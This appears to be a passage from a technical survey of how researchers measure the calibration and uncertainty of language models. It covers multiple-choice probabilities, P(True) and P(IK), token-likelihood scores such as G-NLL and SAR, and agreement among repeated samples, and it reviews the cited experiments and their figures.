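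In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested models that generate text, chiefly T5 and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question-answering datasets. They listed the options under letters in the prompt but scored the full text of each option instead of its letter. On a group of multiple-choice datasets, the 3-billion-parameter T5 got 31% right with an ECE of 23%, while UnifiedQA got 77% right with an ECE of 9.5%. On a much harder set of questions, UnifiedQA got 44% right with an ECE of 22%. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, for example, it gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00.

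UnifiedQA had been trained with log loss, which should favour calibration, but that loss used the probability of the right text among all possible texts, while the experiment compared the right text with only a few listed options. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model further with log loss over the listed options alone, ECE fell from 9.5% to 6.5% on the easier datasets and from 22% to 16% on the harder one. A different loss, which penalises narrow margins between the right option and the others, reduced ECE on the harder set to 14%, and adding temperature scaling reduced it to 7.5%. The larger, 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA was better calibrated even before this further training, with ECEs of 6.7% and 17.5%. Among the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, the larger and more modern networks were worse calibrated.

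The harder set was MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The researchers tested GPT-3, a base model, and took its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly when the prompt included five solved examples and about 37.7% when it included none.

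For each subject, Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy. Without examples in the prompt, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. With examples, the largest gap was 14 points and the correlation was 0.81. GPT-3 also made some very confident mistakes, such as assigning 97.5% probability to the answer that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes, which is the number of pairs.

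Some of these subjects have only 100 test questions, so their accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. Chance therefore contributes to the largest of the 57 gaps, perhaps a good deal to the 14-point gap, but 24 points is too large to explain by chance alone. Comparing averages can also understate miscalibration, because overconfidence on some questions in a subject cancels out underconfidence on others. The ECE within a subject is therefore at least as large as the gap.

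### Why the wording of an option matters

Scoring the full text of an option, as Jiang and colleagues did, confuses the model's probability that the answer is correct with its probability of wording the answer that way. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, so "whirlpool bath" may score lower than "puddle". GPT-3 correctly scored "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it scored "Canada" higher when the other option was "U.S. of A."

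The effect on confidence can be large. In one of their examples, which asks why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" had about −20, though both are good answers. If these were the only two options in a test, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 would give confidences of 98% and 2%. Wording alone can therefore produce the extreme confidences that Jiang and colleagues observed, although nobody has shown how much of UnifiedQA's error it caused. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the correct option "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while the synonym "dedicated" would have had 0.94. Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option reduced ECE on MMLU only from 14.4% to 12.2%, so wording was probably not the only cause of the error.

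Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing out how common the wording is:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | domain phrase)

The domain phrase is a short text that sets up the type of answer without including the question, such as "because" for the question about the bar. An unusual wording has a low probability after both the question and the domain phrase, so the division largely removes its disadvantage. For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61% to 67% on CommonsenseQA. It lowered accuracy from 74% to 63% on the easier part of another science test, ARC, where many correct answers are stock phrases. The score may improve the choice of answer, but it can exceed 1 and is not a probability, so it provides no confidence to calibrate.

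Holtzman and colleagues removed competition completely by reversing the questions in COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, so that each option came first and the model scored the same continuation every time. They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability had done badly, but their results give this only mixed support. Plain probability did better on the reversed questions for four of the eight models, equally well for one and worse for three, including the largest, whose score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Reversing the sentences may also make them less natural, which would hide some of the benefit of removing competition.

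Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found a way to limit how much competition could matter without listing every synonym. Other wordings of the options can have at most the probability that the options themselves do not have. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In general, competition cannot change the chosen answer if

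1 − (total probability of the options) < (probability of the top option) − (probability of the runner-up)

This guarantees the choice but not the confidence. In the example, rescaling gives "whirlpool bath" a confidence of 0.61, but its share with all synonyms included could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. An experiment can therefore pass the test for accuracy and still have a calibration error of several points caused by wording.

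Listing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt also included two solved examples, competition from other wordings could have affected at most 5% of instruct models' answers on any of three datasets. But listing the options made some base models less accurate, including OPT 30B and a smaller version of GPT-3. A model may need some skill to match an answer to an item on a list, and a test with listed options measures this skill along with knowledge.

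Labelling the options with letters removes the competition between wordings, since every option is one token, but other effects of the prompt remain. Holtzman and colleagues mention earlier work that corrected for biases towards labels that are frequent among the solved examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and tokens that are common in text. They also ran GPT-3 on movie-review sentiment with fifteen different prompts, and its accuracy averaged 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points between prompts. If accuracy varies that much, a calibration figure from one prompt reflects the prompt as well as the model. Shuffling the options is a simple way to check for bias towards particular letters, because any confidence that stays with a letter when its content changes is not based on the answer.

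### Lettered options in larger models

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All had the same type of architecture and were trained on 850 billion tokens. They were base models, except in one short test of models after RLHF. The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of tests, and from MMLU, TruthfulQA, LogiQA (logic puzzles) and QuALITY (questions on long passages). The prompt labeled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the model had to reply with only the label.

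In this format the largest models were well calibrated on all of these tests. Calibration improved with size in nearly every case, and adding five solved examples to the prompt improved it further. Calibration was worse in BIG-Bench's usual format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the full answer. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across BIG-Bench tasks, so higher accuracy alone does not explain why the larger models were better calibrated. The largest models were also well calibrated on LogiQA, even though it was difficult for them.

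The TruthfulQA result is surprising because the theory in the previous section allows for poor calibration there. Listing the answer options may partly explain the result. Kadavath and colleagues also found no sign that larger models did worse on TruthfulQA in this format.

Two years earlier, GPT-3 had been poorly calibrated on MMLU. Some of the difference from these results is probably due to the models, but the two papers also measured different things. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at each subject separately, whereas the charts of Kadavath and colleagues combine all subjects, so a model can appear well calibrated overall while being substantially overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others. Their charts also include the probability of every option, and in a four-option test three quarters of those belong to wrong answers. Their ECE uses only the top option, which they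 say gives a larger error.

### "None of the above" and true-or-false questions

To do well with listed options, a model only has to decide which one is better than the others. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to know whether it could judge each option on its own merits, so they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which became the correct answer wherever the last option had been correct. The change left some questions without a clear answer, but they judged that it made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

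Accuracy fell sharply, and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave "none of the above" too little probability. It seems that the models could compare options well but had trouble rejecting all of them. A bias learned from exams in the training text, where that option may seldom be right, seems less likely. Examples in the prompt should correct such a bias, but neither five nor twenty of them solved the problem.

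A true-or-false prompt gives a question and one proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, so the model doesn't have to compare options. Kadavath and colleagues made two such prompts from each BIG-Bench question, one with the correct option and one with a random wrong option. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. So it could judge a single answer to some extent, although a random wrong option is often easy to reject.

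### P(True): judging the model's own answers

The true-or-false format also works for answers the model wrote itself. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, put each one into a prompt as the proposed answer, and took the probability the model assigned to "True" as its confidence. They did this for TriviaQA, arithmetic, GSM8K, LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and HumanEval (writing short programs).

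With a fixed prompt containing six general worked examples, none from the task under test, P(True) separated right from wrong answers but was poorly calibrated. It was typically near 50%, and for arithmetic it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. Using twenty examples from the task itself made P(True) reasonably well calibrated, but AUROC changed much less than calibration did.

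The model's own answers may be hard to judge for two reasons. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that these answers lie close to the boundary between what the model would rate as true and what it would rate as false, since it is unlikely to produce an answer that it would rate as clearly false. In support of this, models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models. The other possible reason is that the share of right answers differs from that in the true-or-false test above, where exactly half of the proposed answers were right. If a model is calibrated on that test, a score of 80% must be four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If only 20% of the model's own answers are right and this ratio stays the same, answers with that score will be right only half the time. Twenty examples from the task give the model a chance to adjust for this. Such an adjustment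 would shift all scores without changing their order, which fits the finding that examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

P(True) improved further when the prompt also listed five sampled answers to the question before asking about one of them. For example, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington as possible answers for the third US president, and then ask whether James Monroe is correct. The list gives the model information about how much its answers vary, which it would otherwise have to work out in a single pass. An answer that differs from most of the others is more likely to be wrong. The improvement was clear on all the short-answer tasks but smaller on GSM8K and HumanEval, perhaps because long solutions differ in so many details that agreement is harder to detect.

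In almost every case, answers with P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this to mean that, as models get larger, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. On arithmetic, GSM8K and HumanEval, the small models got almost everything wrong, so they could appear well calibrated just by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

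### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) is a model's confidence in one proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the chance that a sampled answer to a question will be right. The model estimates this without seeing a proposed answer. They added a small output layer and trained the whole network with it, so the experiment tests what a base model can learn rather than what it can do without this training.

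To create the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the question appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". Log loss on those labels is lowest when the prediction is two thirds, so the model learns to predict a probability even though every label is a yes or a no. The table shows the results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on TriviaQA alone and after training on the first four tasks together. For the AUROC and the Brier score, a question counts as known if more than half of its 30 answers were right.

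| Test | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) was both discriminating and very well calibrated. On other tasks, good discrimination did not guarantee good calibration. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems extremely well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. The ranking had little room to improve, but training on arithmetic cut the Brier score by more than three quarters. On LAMBADA, the model trained on trivia gave low values to nearly every question,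 and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than 0.25. On GSM8K, which was never part of the training, the model was mostly underconfident after training on trivia and overconfident after training on four tasks.

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pre-training data on the TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right (0.46 against 0.41 for one model, and 0.48 against 0.41 for the other). If P(IK) measured only difficulty, both models would give higher values to the same set of questions. But a difference of about 6 points is small, and most of what P(IK) measures may well be general difficulty.

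P(IK) also changed sensibly when the prompt included extra information, which had played no part in its training. It was 18% for a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added to the prompt. Both correct and incorrect hints for GSM8K problems raised P(IK), but correct hints raised it more.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

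A model that is calibrated on listed options may not be calibrated when it has to produce the answer itself. Suppose a question asks when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, with the options 1548, 1648, 1748 and 1848. The model only has to know the century to choose correctly. It could be 98% confident on questions like this and right 98% of the time, yet give the correct year only a third of the time when no options are listed. If the wrong options were 1646, 1647 and 1649, the same model would have to be much less confident to stay calibrated. Its confidence on listed options therefore depends partly on the choice of wrong options, which is not a factor when it answers freely.

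Rescaling also discards how much total probability the model assigned to the options. Even if a model assigns very low probability to all four, the rescaled confidences sum to 1, so at least one is 25% or more. The poor results with "none of the above" suggest that this matters in practice, because only that option can indicate that all the others are wrong.

P(True) and P(IK) come closer to testing free-form answers because the model writes the answers itself. But P(True) needed examples from the task before it was calibrated, and P(IK) needed thousands of marked answers and still failed on unfamiliar tasks. A reliability diagram for a base model on MMLU is therefore a reasonable baseline for another model's choices on MMLU, but a poor one for a reasoning model's confidence in answers it writes itself.

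## Experiments on the probability of a whole written answer

A model assigns a probability to every token of an answer it writes, so experimenters can calculate a confidence score without asking the model anything further. Combining the probabilities is difficult because an answer may have one token or fifty, and most of its tokens may have little to do with whether it is right.

### From token probabilities to one score

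Let p_1 to p_T be the probabilities of the T tokens in an answer. The table shows four simple scores, with their values for the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5:

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T | 0.36 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T) | 0.71 |
| Lowest token probability | min(p_1, …, p_T) | 0.50 |
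| Mean token entropy | (H_1 + … + H_T) / T | depends on the other tokens |

Researchers usually work with the negative logarithm of the sequence likelihood, here 1.02, because the product of many small probabilities can become too small for a computer to represent accurately. The length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and its reciprocal is the perplexity, 1.41 in the example. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists perplexity and sequence likelihood among the measures that need only one answer.

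Mean token entropy also depends on the tokens the model could have written but didn't. At position t, the entropy is H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) ln p_t(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. If the model had just one alternative at each position in the example, the mean would be 0.51. If the remaining probability of 0.5 at the third position were instead spread evenly over fifty alternatives, the mean would be 1.16, but the other three scores would stay the same.

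Of the four measures, only the sequence likelihood is the probability that the model gives a whole answer in one exact wording. The length-normalised likelihood also lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability of the answer. If a model chooses among eight equally likely three-token answers, and each token has probability 0.5, every answer has a length-normalised likelihood of 0.5, so the eight values add up to 4 instead of 1.

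### Scores from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation studied such scores before chatbots became common, because users need to know which translations to distrust. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) had professional translators rate machine translations of Wikipedia sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared the ratings with the translation system's probabilities, using 1,000 test sentences for each of six language pairs.

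The mean log-probability of the tokens correlated with the ratings at 0.65 for Romanian to English but only 0.21 for English to German. Nearly all the German translations were good, which left little variation to predict. Mean token entropy predicted the ratings better than mean log-probability for Sinhala and Nepali, the two languages with the least training data, and worse for the other four pairs.

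Averaging log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer can hide low values on the important words. Two translations from Estonian, with human ratings of 62 and 1, had mean log-probabilities of −0.50 and −0.48, so the much worse translation scored slightly higher. Its common function words had very high probabilities, which made up for low ones on the words that carried the meaning. Using the lowest token probability avoids this averaging, but that token may belong to an unimportant word, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an improbable token.

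Fomicheva and colleagues got better results with dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. They kept it on while scoring each translation 30 times, and averaged the log-probabilities. This raised the correlation for all six language pairs, with the largest gain for Estonian, from 0.49 to 0.64. They took the improvement as a sign that the ordinary probabilities were poorly calibrated, but that doesn't follow, because correlation measures how closely scores track the ratings and would be the same if every score were doubled.

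### Splitting uncertainty with an ensemble

A model may be uncertain because a question has several good answers, or because it has learned too little about the subject. To separate the two, Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, used an ensemble, which is a group of models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They split the total uncertainty as follows:

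entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the models + disagreement between the models

The average entropy measures uncertainty in the data, and the disagreement measures uncertainty in the model. Suppose two models choose between two words. If both give each word 50%, the total is 0.69, all of it uncertainty in the data. If one model gives the first word 99% and the other gives it 1%, the averaged prediction is still 50%, so the total is still 0.69. But each model's entropy is only 0.06, so the remaining 0.64 is disagreement.

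The exact calculation for whole texts would require summing over every possible text. Malinin and Gales approximated it from the few best candidates the system finds when it translates, and divided by length to compare long and short texts. They trained ten models for each of two translation tasks and six for speech recognition.

To test error detection, Malinin and Gales replaced the most uncertain outputs with correct ones and measured how quickly average quality rose, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. For English to German, the ensemble's length-normalised likelihood of its own translation scored 46, mean token entropy scored 28, and the best measure of disagreement scored 29. They explain that entropy reflects the chance of any error at a position, whereas token probability concerns the word the model wrote. Fomicheva and colleagues also found that entropy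 did worse for English to German.

Disagreement among the ensemble's models was more useful for recognising unfamiliar input. When given French sentences, the English-to-German ensemble tended to copy the words into its output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore usually lower for French input than for English, and it had an AUROC of 0.22 for telling the two apart, far below chance. The best measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.80.

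Few researchers have been able to repeat this with large language models. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that training several such models independently is often too expensive. Most later work uses one model and estimates only its predictive entropy, by sampling several answers and averaging their negative log-likelihoods. The translation results suggest that this detects ordinary errors almost as well. But it leaves out the part of the uncertainty that revealed the copied French, so a model that is confidently wrong on an unfamiliar subject may well get a low uncertainty score.

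### Length and wording

Each additional token can only lower the sequence likelihood. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer has a likelihood of 0.73 and a twenty-token answer has a likelihood of 0.12.

Length normalisation gives both answers 0.9, but it can hide a doubtful fact. Suppose a twenty-token sentence includes a date with probability 0.2, and every other token has probability 0.99. The sequence likelihood is 0.17, close to the model's confidence in the date, while the length-normalised likelihood is 0.91. If the model had written only the date, both scores would have been 0.2.

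Kuhn and colleagues point out that length normalisation relies on the assumption that long answers are, on average, no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true. But reference answers in TriviaQA are typically short, so a long answer may well be more likely to be wrong. In that case, normalisation discards useful evidence by removing the effect of length.

The other problem is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The sequence likelihood of "Paris" is only 0.5, but the two correct wordings have a total probability of 0.9. If the model is right on 90% of such questions, its probabilities for meanings are calibrated, but its sequence likelihoods make it look very underconfident. Normalising for length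 can't fix this, because the other 0.4 belongs to a different wording. The direct remedy is to sample several answers and group them by meaning.

### Weighting tokens by relevance

Long answers are difficult partly because some tokens carry little meaning. Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, consider the answer "density of an object" to a question about the ratio of mass to volume. Only "density" matters, but an improbable "of" can contribute most of the uncertainty. In answers from OPT-13b, a base model, they found that most tokens had low relevance and that together these tokens accounted for most of the total uncertainty.

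Their method, SAR, deletes one token at a time and uses a separate network to measure how similar the shortened answer is to the original, taking the question into account. The relevance of a token is 1 minus that similarity. SAR divides each relevance by the sum over all tokens, so that the weights w_t add up to 1, and calculates

token-level score = −Σ_t w_t ln p_t

With equal weights, the score is the negative log of the length-normalised likelihood. In the example with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.34. It rises to 0.59 if the third token has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, and falls to 0.18 if the first token has the weight of 0.8 instead.

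A second component works on several sampled answers. It adds to the likelihood of each answer the likelihoods of the others, weighted by their similarity to it:

sentence-level score of answer j = −ln( p(j) + (1/t) × Σ_k g(j, k) p(k) )

Here the sum runs over the other answers, g is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1, and t sets how much the other answers affect each score. The method then averages the scores. In the Paris example, if t = 1, the two Paris answers have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0 to "London", the average falls from 1.30 to 0.84.

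Duan and colleagues tested SAR on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, with four instruct models of 13 or 33 billion parameters. They sampled five answers per question and counted an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference. The average AUROC was 0.675 for predictive entropy, 0.644 for length-normalised entropy, 0.678 with token weighting, 0.727 with sentence-level support, and 0.724 with token weighting and sentence-level support combined.

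Token weighting clearly outperformed length normalisation but barely outperformed plain predictive entropy, which uses no weights and no second network. Almost all of SAR's advantage came from comparing several answers, so the results support using agreement among samples more than weighting tokens by relevance.

Token weights also leave the wording problem largely unsolved. Suppose the model starts its answer with "It's" with probability 0.4, and then writes "Paris" with near certainty. If all the weight falls on "Paris", the answer "It's Paris" scores close to 1, while the bare answer "Paris" scores 0.5. The two answers mean the same thing, and neither score matches their combined probability of 0.9.

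Fadeeva and others proposed claim-conditioned probability in 2024 to check individual facts in longer texts. The method accounts for different wordings within the answer. At each position it takes the most probable alternative tokens, and a separate network classifies each one by whether it would preserve the meaning of the text so far, contradict it or make a different sort of claim. The score is the total probability of the alternatives that preserve the meaning, divided by the total probability of those that preserve or contradict it.

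Suppose a biography begins "The composer was born in", and the model assigns the next token a probability of 0.3 for "Vienna", 0.1 for "Salzburg" and a total of 0.6 for various years. A year would answer a different question, so the method ignores the years and gives "Vienna" a value of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A claim's score is the product of these values over its tokens, so it doesn't depend on the length of the rest of the text. Each probability is still conditional on the earlier text, so an early error can make later errors that are consistent with it look probable.

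### The likelihood of the most probable answer

The methods described so far add further steps to the sequence likelihood. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that many of these steps are unnecessary if one uses the likelihood of the model's most probable answer.

Their argument starts from the loss behind each measure. Predictive entropy is the average log loss a model would have if answers followed its own probabilities. Estimating it requires a sample of answers, and improbable ones can change the estimate a great deal. Aichberger and colleagues replace log loss with the zero-one score, which is 0 if the outcome is the model's most probable answer and 1 otherwise. Its expected value is

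1 − p(most probable answer)

so the likelihood of a single text is enough. Finding that text exactly would mean searching every possible answer. Their method, G-NLL, approximates it by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and adds up the negative log-probabilities:

G-NLL = −Σ_t ln( max_v p_t(v) )

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer. If the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most likely continuations have probabilities of 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, greedy decoding chooses A and finds an answer with a likelihood of 0.30, missing one with 0.36. This seems to matter little in practice. On TriviaQA, a broader search improved AUROC only slightly, while scoring a random sample instead of the greedy answer lowered it substantially.

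The derivation justifies less than it may appear to, because the zero-one score, although proper, depends only on which answer ranks first. Like accuracy, it does not penalize a model for reporting the wrong confidence in that answer.

Aichberger and colleagues tested G-NLL on TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions from Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary maths problems). They used base and instruct versions of three models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion. The models answered in a short phrase or a full sentence. The rival methods had ten sampled answers per question, and G-NLL had one. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models:

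| Answers and marking | G-NLL | Predictive entropy | Length-normalised predictive entropy | Best rival overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, marked by word overlap | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Short, marked by a language model | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sentence, marked by a language model | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

G-NLL averaged 0.721 over all settings. The next best method, a form of semantic entropy that counts how many samples share each meaning, averaged 0.707. G-NLL came first in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer length and marking method, but in none of the three with the 70-billion-parameter instruct model, which is the most similar to the models people use.

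The advantage is small, but even equal performance would be notable, because G-NLL needs only a tenth as many answers and no network to compare them. The result also undermines some earlier comparisons because, as Aichberger and colleagues note, many papers tested their methods against a length-normalised likelihood or the likelihood of an arbitrary sample instead of this stronger baseline. Aichberger and colleagues did not test SAR. Its average of 0.724 comes from different models and marking, so comparing it with G-NLL's figure doesn't show which method is better.

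The way answers were graded for correctness affected the results more than the choice of confidence score. For short answers, grading with a language model instead of word overlap lowered the AUROC of G-NLL by about 0.11. This may be partly because extra words reduce both an answer's likelihood and its overlap with a short reference.

Changing from phrases to sentences reduced performance by about another 0.10. This is expected because G-NLL does not correct for length or wording, and a sentence gives the model many more ways to word the same fact. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores meaning. They describe a version that would use the most probable meaning, but it would need several samples, which would eliminate the savings in computation.

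Results on length normalisation are mixed. Duan and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC of predictive entropy. Aichberger and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC for short answers and made no difference for sentence-length answers. Whether it helps seems to depend on the models, the questions and how the answers are marked, as Kuhn and colleagues argued.

### Ranking without calibration

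Fomicheva and colleagues reported correlations, and Malinin and Gales reported mostly rankings. Duan and colleagues reported AUROC, as did Aichberger and colleagues. None of these figures shows whether answers with a likelihood of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Malinin and Gales left the calibration of their speech models to future work.

When researchers studied the calibration of whole texts, the result depended on what they counted as correct. Fomicheva and colleagues describe two earlier studies of translation. One compared a system's probabilities with how often its output matched a reference translation, and found them poorly calibrated. The other compared the probabilities with the variety of translations that people produce, and found them well calibrated. Because a sentence has many good translations, a system's probabilities can match how often people use each one even if its output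 rarely matches a single reference.

Researchers can still fit a curve from likelihood to confidence on marked answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, include one such method, Platt scaling, among the ten that they compare on eleven models. It learns two numbers, a and b:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

If a is positive, AUROC stays the same. The fitted values depend on the form of the answers. If a model is right 90% of the time when its short answers have a likelihood of 0.5, the curve will map 0.5 to 0.9. When the same model writes full sentences, its answers may be just as reliable but have a likelihood of 0.1, and the curve will then give far too low a confidence.

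Even confidence scores that discriminate well may carry little information about the particular answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a method that based its confidence on how hard each question was and ignored the model's answer. Its ECE was 0.01, and its AUROC was 0.83, which was higher than the average for any method in either comparison above. It would still give the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In their experiments with real models, most methods gave similar confidence to different wordings of one answer but distinguished poorly between answers with different meanings.

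An AUROC for an instruct model's sequence likelihood is not a baseline for claims about a reasoning model's calibration. At most, it can be compared with another AUROC on the same questions, with answers of similar length graded the same way.

All these scores also require access to the model's probabilities. G-NLL needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which interfaces to modern models typically provide, according to Aichberger and colleagues. Mean token entropy needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every step, and dropout requires control of the network itself. When an interface returns only text, experimenters have to rely on repeated samples or the model's stated confidence.

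## Experiments with repeated sampling

Even when an interface returns only text, an experimenter can ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a measure of the model's uncertainty. A model that puts almost all its probability on one answer will repeat it nearly every time, and the answers will vary more if the probability is spread over many.

Sampling avoids some problems with sequence likelihood. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two votes for the same answer, whatever their separate likelihoods. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, also point out that the likelihood doesn't account for some steps between the model and its final answer, such as changes to the sampling settings or the extraction of a short answer from a longer text. Repeated samples go through all these steps, so their frequencies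 reflect them.

### Agreement as a confidence

Wang and others introduced self-consistency in 2022 as a way to make models more accurate. The model writes several chains of thought for one question, and the software returns the most common final answer. Later researchers used that answer's share of the samples as a measure of confidence. If 28 of 40 samples give the same answer, the confidence is 0.7. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes this share as the most common sample-based measure of confidence.

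The share of samples that give an answer estimates the probability that the model gives that answer under the chosen sampling settings. If that probability is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.07 with 40.

Cole and colleagues tested the calibration of two such scores on PaLM, a base model from Google. They drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.5, plus one greedy answer, which they marked right or wrong. The first score, repetition, is the share of samples that exactly match the greedy answer. The second, diversity, is 1 minus the ratio of distinct answers to samples. The table compares both with the sequence likelihood and with P(True). The questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, are ones that annotators considered unambiguous, while AmbigQA includes many ambiguous ones.

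| Score | Natural Questions, AUROC / ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC / ECE | AmbigQA, AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.843 / 0.141 | 0.826 / 0.205 | 0.731 / 0.316 |
| Repetition | 0.830 / 0.103 | 0.844 / 0.052 | 0.821 / 0.120 |
| Diversity | 0.814 / 0.152 | 0.829 / 0.080 | 0.767 / 0.114 |
| P(True) | 0.712 / 0.242 | 0.740 / 0.199 | not tested |

On the first two datasets, repetition ranked answers about as well as the likelihood did, and its main advantage was better calibration. On AmbigQA, repetition was better at both ranking and calibration. Part of that gap may be because the model had to write out its interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering, and the extra words lower the likelihood.

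The ECE of diversity is hard to interpret because the score isn't an estimate of any probability. When all the samples agree, diversity is 0.90 with ten samples but 0.67 with three. On Natural Questions, its ECE was 0.132 with three samples, 0.086 with five and 0.152 with ten, while its AUROC rose steadily from 0.749 to 0.814. More samples improved the ranking but shifted the scores, first towards the model's accuracy and then away from it.

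Samples can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" has a different answer for each game in the series. Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and the model is 95% sure of its answer under each. Its most common answer will then appear in only about 48% of the samples. If the grader accepts the answer to either reading, the model is right 95% of the time and looks very underconfident. If the grader accepts only the reading the questioner intended, 48% is about the right confidence. Cole and colleagues also tried to predict from the samples which questions were ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "ambiguous". The spread of answers therefore gives little indication of whether the model doesn't know the answer or the question is ambiguous.

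### Other ways to count the votes

The share of the top answer ignores how the remaining votes are distributed. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues compared it with two alternatives in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2024). One is the gap between the shares of the top two answers. The other is 1 minus the normalized entropy of the votes, which is their entropy divided by the maximum possible for that number of distinct answers. If the votes split 70%, 20% and 10%, the three scores are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.27.

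These numbers differ so much that at most one of them can be calibrated. The entropy score is also zero whenever the votes split evenly, whether between two answers or among forty.

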